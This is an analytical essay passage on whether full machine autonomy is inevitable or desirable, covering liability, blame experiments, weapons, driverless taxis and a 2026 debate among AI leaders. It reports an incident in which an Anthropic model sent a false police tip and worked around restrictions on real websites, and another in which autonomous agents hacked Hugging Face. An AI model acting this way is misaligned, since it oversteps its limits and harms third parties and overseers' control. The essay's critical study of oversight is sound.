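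So the operator does not always bear all the blame, even when he was plainly careless. The victims' lawyers had much to gain by pursuing Tesla, because McGee could never have paid such a sum, and the law let the jury split the fault. It also helped that an expert hired by the victims recovered important crash data from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find the data. Tesla denied hiding anything. Victims who cannot afford such an expert may find it much harder to prove what the car detected.

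### How people divide blame in experiments

Real verdicts depend on lawyers and evidence, so psychologists have also tested people's reactions to invented crashes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described cars with two drivers, one in charge and the other able to step in. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories both drivers made a mistake, because the one in charge was heading for a pedestrian and the other failed to intervene. In others only the second driver made a mistake, by taking over unnecessarily and hitting someone.

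When only one driver made a mistake, participants in a study by Awad and colleagues blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries may be too lenient with faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

The Florida jury also put most of the fault on the driver, McGee, though he may have deserved it. In other experiments, such as those in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Peng Liu and Yong Du, 2022), participants tended to blame the automation and its makers more than the human driver. People have no fixed tendency to excuse machines. Their reactions to the short stories used in these experiments evidently depend on details such as what each driver did wrong and whether the question mentions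 the manufacturer.

### Cheating through a machine

People who expect a machine to take some of the blame may also behave worse. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the share of participants who stayed honest depended on how they instructed the machine.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
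| Rules | Specified what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose a set of past reports for the machine to learn from | Roughly half |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12 to 16% |

A participant who wrote the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" had told the machine to lie, while one who turned the dial towards profit got much the same result without having to spell out the lie. The pattern held whether using the machine was mandatory or optional.

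The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. Managers have long told staff to hit a target without asking how they will do it, but staff can refuse, as the human agents in these experiments often did.

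The sums were small and the only victims were the researchers, so the percentages may not carry over to a business. But the head of the claims agency could do something similar if she gave the program the goal of cutting costs and it learned to refuse claimants who were unlikely to appeal.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Sometimes an AI agent does something nobody wanted, and there is no driver or caseworker nearby to blame. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

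Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also covered other actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by United States government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

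The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In Pennsylvania, a person who knowingly gives the police false information can face criminal charges, but nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it. The company did answer for the tip, in that it investigated, published an account and changed its practice. But this depended on Anthropic finding the tip in its own records, because the police had little reason to trace a message marked as spam. If the tip had been more believable, detectives could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person.

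## Whether full autonomy is the natural endpoint

Many people in the AI industry expect machines eventually to make nearly all the decisions that operators make now, with nobody approving or supervising them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines come to match or beat human operators at one task after another.
2. Once a machine is better at a task, a person who approves or supervises its decisions adds cost, delay and mistakes.
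3. Competition rewards the companies and armies that remove that person.
4. Removing the person loses nothing of value, because the machine's decisions are equivalent to the operator's.

The first three premises support a forecast that full autonomy will happen. The claim that it should happen also needs the fourth. Calling full autonomy "natural" blurs the two claims, and many people who accept the forecast dislike it. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no person involved. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to this view "reluctantly" and was not sure society was ready.

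### Removing the person to save money

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend both claims in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

Barnett and colleagues argue first that full automation is inevitable. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in two places at once. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently found the same way of making aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for two inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Countries can give up a technology if something else works about as well, as with nuclear power, but they kept nuclear weapons because nothing else is as powerful. In their view, AI also has no comparable substitute. They argue that a worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, while a thousand robots could clean a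 thousand rooms with no workers, so companies that use the robots will outcompete those that don't.

The telephone story is good evidence that the world would have had telephones without Alexander Graham Bell, but much weaker evidence about how people use an invention, including who has to approve what it does. Nuclear weapons, the best example in the essay, have spread to nine countries, and none is known to have let a computer decide to launch them.

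In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people can also influence the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up some relative to others. Even if fully autonomous agents are coming, it could matter a great deal whether good tools for checking them come first.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that full automation is desirable because it would bring material abundance and cures that greatly extend people's lives. Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but the benefits they describe could be real. Those benefits would come from machines doing research and other work well, however. Whether a person should approve what the machines do with the results is a separate question. Someone who decided once a month whether a new drug should go into human trials would hardly delay these benefits.

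*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, better explains why the human operator tends to be removed. It responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by building only tools, which recommend an action and leave a person to carry it out. One problem with this proposal is that, by *Amdahl's law*, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose the claims program needs one second for a file and the officer needs sixty to approve the result. Making the program ten times faster would save 0.9 of the 61 seconds, while removing the officer would save 60.

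Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computers did most of the playing, and people won by choosing well between their suggestions. From about 2007, people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing opening moves.

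Chess supports the second premise well, because only the result is at stake and everybody agrees on how to measure it. Yet people still play, and the most famous tournaments are between humans, who may not consult a computer, because spectators care who finds the moves.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can give advice, as a tool does, when acting gains nothing, and do better when acting helps. The proof assumes, as Gwern notes, that the agent learns when not to act. It also compares only how well each system reaches its goal, so it doesn't show that people should let the better one act. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern's aim was to warn that a safety plan would be unstable, not to recommend that anyone abandon it.

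Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, applied the third premise to the whole economy in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. In the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than rivals whose staff merely use AI. If people only slow this company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to stop making the decisions themselves. If that happens everywhere, people lose control of commerce without anyone having chosen this. Ball, who was speaking for himself rather than OpenAI, thinks people should prevent it.

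*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process in politics and culture as well as the economy. People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. A government that needs no human officials does not have to worry that they will refuse an order. This is a problem for the fourth premise even if each automated decision is as good as the one it replaced. Comparing decisions one at a time would not reveal the loss of influence, because it appears only when a great many people have been replaced.

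### The argument from speed

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), Thomas Adams, a retired American army officer, predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. He expected people to keep a formal role while computers made more and more of the real decisions.

An attack can leave too little time for a person to approve the response. Suppose a missile skims the sea at 700 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in about 29 seconds. If the crew takes 15 seconds to confirm the target and the defences need another 15 to hit it, the missile reaches the ship first. Navies accepted this long ago, and the American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order.

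This is a strong case for autonomy when seconds matter and almost nothing except a weapon behaves like the target. Even then, designers can describe the target too broadly, as they did with the Patriot system that shot down the Tornado in 2003. Speed is no reason to let a machine decide whether to fire at the soldier who is bathing, because a human operator probably has time to decide.

A more general version of the argument is that a side whose drones wait for approval to fire may lose to a side whose drones don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies might one day need autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies start using them. A shortage of overseers also creates pressure toward autonomy. Gwern reports that the United States Air Force has found it very hard to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the overseers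 are starting to approve decisions without scrutinizing them.

In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that armies would have good moral reasons to use autonomous weapons, apart from any pressure they feel to do so. Remote-controlled drones already protect soldiers from being killed, and autonomous ones could also spare them the psychological and moral harm of killing. Because a machine can be put at greater risk than a soldier, it might also be able to disable enemies without killing them. Riesen limits his case substantially, to weapons that reliably obey the laws of war.

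A supplier can resist the pressure, but it risks losing business. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the Pentagon without a promise that its technology would not power autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a threat to its supply chain, which could have forced firms such as Amazon and Google to cut their ties with it, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained of depending on one provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". If other companies will supply the technology without that promise, Anthropic's refusal may only change which company the Pentagon buys from.

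### Three myths and seven

Some engineers think the whole picture of progress is wrong. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who has piloted undersea robots, attacked it in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) as a set of three myths:

- *Linear progress* is the belief that machines advance from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy.
- *Replacement* is the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one.
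- *Full autonomy* is the belief that robots can operate entirely on their own.

Mindell's evidence comes mostly from fields where people have used robots for decades. MIT News' *Robots and us* reports his finding that undersea vehicles, which engineers once expected to become fully automatic, work better with even a little communication with people. Apollo's planners first imagined astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling the moon landings with a computer's help. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Mindell pointed out that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than American ones because Soviet computers were worse. The most automated machine is therefore not always the most advanced. He recommended a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, and said progress has no natural direction because people choose which kind they want.

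Bradshaw and colleagues went further in 2013 and listed seven myths:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning what to develop.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
6. More autonomous machines simply substitute for people or multiply their abilities.
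7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The sixth is the substitution myth, which the studies of cockpits and control rooms had already undermined. The first is the most useful here. Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into *self-sufficiency* (what a machine can do without help) and *self-directedness* (how free it is from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because a mistake would have been very expensive. A large team of engineers planned their movements in detail instead. Bradshaw and colleagues call it under-reliance when people allow a machine less freedom than its abilities justify, and over-trust when they allow it more.

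The endpoint argument has a gap, because its first premise is about self-sufficiency, but its supporters use "full autonomy" to mean self-directedness. A claims program that can decide every file correctly could still have to wait for an officer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the same point about newer systems, treating an agent's autonomy as a choice its developers make separately from its abilities. The paper describes five roles for the user, from operator to observer, and shows how the same agent, with the same tools, could work with a user in any of them.

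So people do not have to give a machine more freedom when it becomes more capable. But supporters of the endpoint argument can accept this, because their second and third premises are meant to explain why people will choose to.

In a 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also told it to stop debating levels of autonomy and stop using them as a roadmap. The board argued, in a passage quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, that a mission consists of many functions, which change and overlap. A drone might hold its course automatically while one person studies its pictures and another decides what to do about them. Rating the whole drone at level 4 or level 7 doesn't show how these functions are divided, and it encourages buyers to think that the next model should be one level higher. The board added that there are no fully autonomous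 machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

That last comparison is true, but a soldier on a long patrol depends on others for food, orders and transport, and still decides alone whether to shoot. People who worry about autonomous weapons are worried about that decision, and the weapon's dependence on a mechanic doesn't address their concern.

### Driverless taxis and the people behind them

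In 2015 Mindell expected fully driverless cars only in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World. He also said there was no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer, which was correct at the time.

Waymo's cars now drive with nobody at the wheel on ordinary streets in cities such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so he was wrong about the niches. They have also crashed less often than human drivers, which is the kind of evidence that was missing.

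He was right that people would remain somewhere in the network. When a Waymo car is unsure whether a road is closed, for example, it can send its camera views and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the car's software can reject the suggestion. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A wrong answer from an assistant led a car in Austin to drive past a school bus. Other people clean and charge the cars. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid food couriers to close doors that passengers left open, because the car can't leave with a door open.

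Staffing varies a lot between companies. Waymo's rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. Its chief executive said the cars got remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Waymo's figure of one assistant for every 43 cars leaves out its other staff, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but a "driverless" service can need more workers than cars.

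A Waymo car is fully autonomous in almost every decision to brake, turn or change lanes, because nobody approves or supervises what it does, but not in the few decisions it refers to an assistant. Mindell could argue that one assistant for 43 cars still counts as a human in the network, but if that is enough to refute full autonomy, no machine that needs someone to repair it or close its door could ever be fully autonomous, and his claim would be true whatever happened on the roads. The direction of change also favours his opponents, since Waymo changed its software after the San Francisco power cut so that the cars would ask for confirmation less often.

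Mindell's other cases came from the deep sea, space and aviation, where communication improved faster than the machines' judgement. They were good evidence about the machines of those decades, but weaker evidence about machines that would learn from millions of miles of driving.

### Machines that are no longer limited to one task

Bradshaw and colleagues also predicted that "for the foreseeable future" even the most capable machines would have a limited range of abilities, while people would remain far better at learning, observing and adapting to context. That was reasonable in 2013, when chess programs could only play chess.

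Models of the same general kind can now write code, find security flaws and prove theorems without being rebuilt for each task. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Ball described how AI systems had found critical security flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. In November a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic persuaded industry insiders that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was close.

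Much of the engineers' case for keeping people involved relied on the prediction that people would always be better at coping with the unexpected. If they are, a person in the loop is always worth having. Without that prediction, someone has to check whether a person is worth having for each task.

Newer failures also differ from those the engineers studied. The Straits Times lists the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by autonomous agents developed by OpenAI among the incidents of summer 2026 that made people fear losing control. These agents were capable enough to break into a technology company, so the problem was not over-trust in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense. Under their scheme, designers justify giving a machine more freedom by making it more capable, but greater capability doesn't stop a machine from using its abilities to do the wrong thing.

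Unlike either side, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the economic effects of AI will take decades, that people and organisations will stay in control, and that a growing share of everyone's job will consist of controlling AI. Programmers who now spend their days reviewing AI-written code fit the last prediction well. Whether this arrangement lasts or gives way to full autonomy depends on whether their reviewing improves the code.

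### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject the endpoint whether or not it is likely. Most of them worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later hacked. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI agents differ in how much they control, from a model whose output only gets printed, through one that chooses which of the developer's tools to use, to one that writes and runs new code.
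2. The more control people cede, the greater the risks to safety, security and privacy, because small errors can combine and developers can't block actions they did not foresee.
3. Semi-autonomous agents keep many of the benefits with less of the risk.
4. So nobody should develop the fully autonomous kind.

They support the second step by examining how 14 values, such as accuracy, equity and truthfulness, change as agents gain autonomy. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

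The example is powerful because a mistake would have been irreversible and about as bad as possible. It doesn't show that a person should check an agent that sorts holiday photographs. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but they also write in their survey of values that more autonomous agents could offer more help and, if accurate, more efficiency. They describe the risks and benefits without measuring them, so their analysis can't show which are larger.

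Another difficulty is that they define a fully autonomous agent in two ways, first as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints" and elsewhere as one that creates and runs new code. Ordinary coding agents now routinely do the second, usually inside limits that a developer has set. If only the first definition counts, the recommendation is much easier to accept, since few people want software that can ignore every limit. But it then does not settle most of what people argue about, such as whether an agent inside such limits should refuse a disability claim when nobody is supervising it.

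Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that fully autonomous AI could make up for human error and irrationality. They reply that people should always keep some control, however capable AI becomes. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, put the objection more bluntly to Axios in 2025, saying that people are used to trusting humans but "not all humans are trustworthy".

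Later work by two of the same researchers raises a harder problem for their position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions that the agent produces faster than she can read about them. She stops paying close attention, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

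Supporters of full autonomy could cite nearly all of this to defend their second premise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw the opposite conclusion and want developers to redesign the work. They suggest deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that help a person reorient herself, rotating overseers before they tire, and regular practice at the underlying task. These measures take time and money. A company that adopts them will be slower than one that doesn't, so the third premise still needs an answer, perhaps a requirement that every company adopt them.

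*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that the rush to full autonomy is premature. It describes an "autonomy-first" mindset, in which researchers assume that less human involvement is always better. Calling full autonomy premature is easier to defend than ruling it out permanently, but better machines could overturn that claim.

### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

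Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November 2026 that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to her sources, supporters of this view compare it to driverless cars. They think that once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over such decisions. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". She also noted his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

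Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and accused his critics of confusing two things. The first is letting AI govern. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same reply works "word for word" against government by AI.

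The second is letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view of this mixed. Such automation will often save lives, but he would consider limits where it threatens jobs too quickly, where people would rather do something themselves, and where AI builds the next generation of AI. He does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

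The table lists what other leaders said, based on Mills, Castro (2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) and Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

| Person | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Gradually handing society's future to AI is a "terrible idea", and people must stay in control |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | People should not accept a "handover" of society to AI |
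| Dean Ball, OpenAI | Many people in AI safety expect a handover, and some welcome it; he opposes it |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Sided with Amodei against slogans about human control |
| Elon Musk | Predicts that people will be "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, and backs technology to enhance the human brain |

The two main rivals reject government by AI in almost the same words, since Amodei also called it a "terrible idea". He argued that they differ little on tasks either, because every company sells systems that do more and more on their own. That seems right, though it counts against all the companies. The Straits Times points out that Anthropic told investors each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, while Amodei did not say where he would draw the line. Altman's company faces the same question. Amodei answered criticism of his remark about weapons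 by citing the refusal that had so harmed Anthropic at the Pentagon, but he did not mention his remark about life-critical cases.

His distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful in clear cases, such as a car braking, where the machine governs nobody. But refusing a woman's disability claim is both a specific task and an exercise of public power over her. An agency could automate thousands of such tasks, each with a sensible justification, until people no longer carried out a large part of government. Ball's imaginary company likewise automates one justified task after another until people no longer do much of its work.

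Ball's reason for resisting full autonomy doesn't depend on who decides better. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* summarises it as the view that humanity built civilisation and is therefore entitled to keep running it. The reviewer shares his aim but thinks he needs to explain what makes human rule valuable. The criticism is fair, because founders sometimes have to give up control of companies they run badly. Amodei's argument looks stronger. People who must live under a decision have a claim to take part in making it, whoever built the institutions.

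Neither argument explains how people would stay in charge of systems much more capable than themselves. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this and other proposals in *Being Against Handoverism* and concludes that the companies' only stable alternative to a handover is not building superintelligence at all. Human control under Barak's plan would be very indirect, because machines would do nearly all of the checking, though people might still set the goals and hold the power to stop everything.

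### What the United States and China have said

Governments have been willing to rule out full autonomy in at least one case. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Their positions on other weapons leave much more room for autonomy. The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and a commander might satisfy it by setting a weapon's targets and limits in advance. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described these as weapons that could not be stopped once launched, killed indiscriminately and changed their own behaviour in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want such weapons,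 so the ban would restrict them very little.

Promises of this kind are also hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval can be made to fire without it by changing only its software. Each side then has some reason to suspect the other, which adds to the pressure Amodei described. The nuclear promise is easier to keep because neither country gains much by breaking it, and a computer that launched by mistake would destroy the country that owned it too.

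### Which premise fails

Suppose a machine's decisions are equivalent to an operator's in outcome and in nothing else. The first premise is then true, and the second is partly true. A person who overrules a more accurate machine will often make things worse. But the operator also handled telephone calls and noticed odd patterns, and removing her removes that work too, so the savings are smaller than they look. Somebody elsewhere may have to do it instead, as Waymo found with its remote assistants.

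The third premise can hold even when the fourth is false. Suppose a haulage firm with driverless lorries pays remote supervisors $1.5 million a year, and they prevent 20 crashes that would each do $200,000 of harm to other people. Dismissing them saves the firm $1.5 million and costs the public $4 million. If the public bears that cost, competition favours firms that dismiss their supervisors. If the law makes the firm pay, dismissing them loses it $2.5 million, so it has reason to keep them. If the supervisors prevented only five crashes, the harm would be $1 million, and the firm would save money by dismissing them under either rule.

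The strength of competitive pressure towards full autonomy therefore depends largely on who is liable for mistakes, which legislatures can change. They have less control over competition between countries, because no court can hold an army liable for starting an arms race.

Giving machine decisions the same legal effect as human decisions removes an obstacle to full autonomy without providing a reason for it. A statute can give a program's refusals the same force as an official's, but that will not make the woman with multiple sclerosis any better off.

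None of this is enough to establish the fourth premise. It fails wherever people have a good claim to something the machine doesn't supply, such as a decision-maker who can refuse a bad order or someone who can fairly be blamed. Those who accept the dignity argument will add a decision-maker who understands what is at stake. The premise seems true for lifts, because passengers want to reach their floor unharmed and know whom to sue if they don't. It is much more doubtful for prison sentences and disability claims, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

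The fourth premise is false, but it does not follow that a person must approve every decision. An officer who clicks "approve" sixty times an hour supplies almost none of what the machine lacks. An official who never sees most of the letters before they go out may supply much more if she limits the program to cases she understands, tests it with difficult files and has to face the people it refuses.
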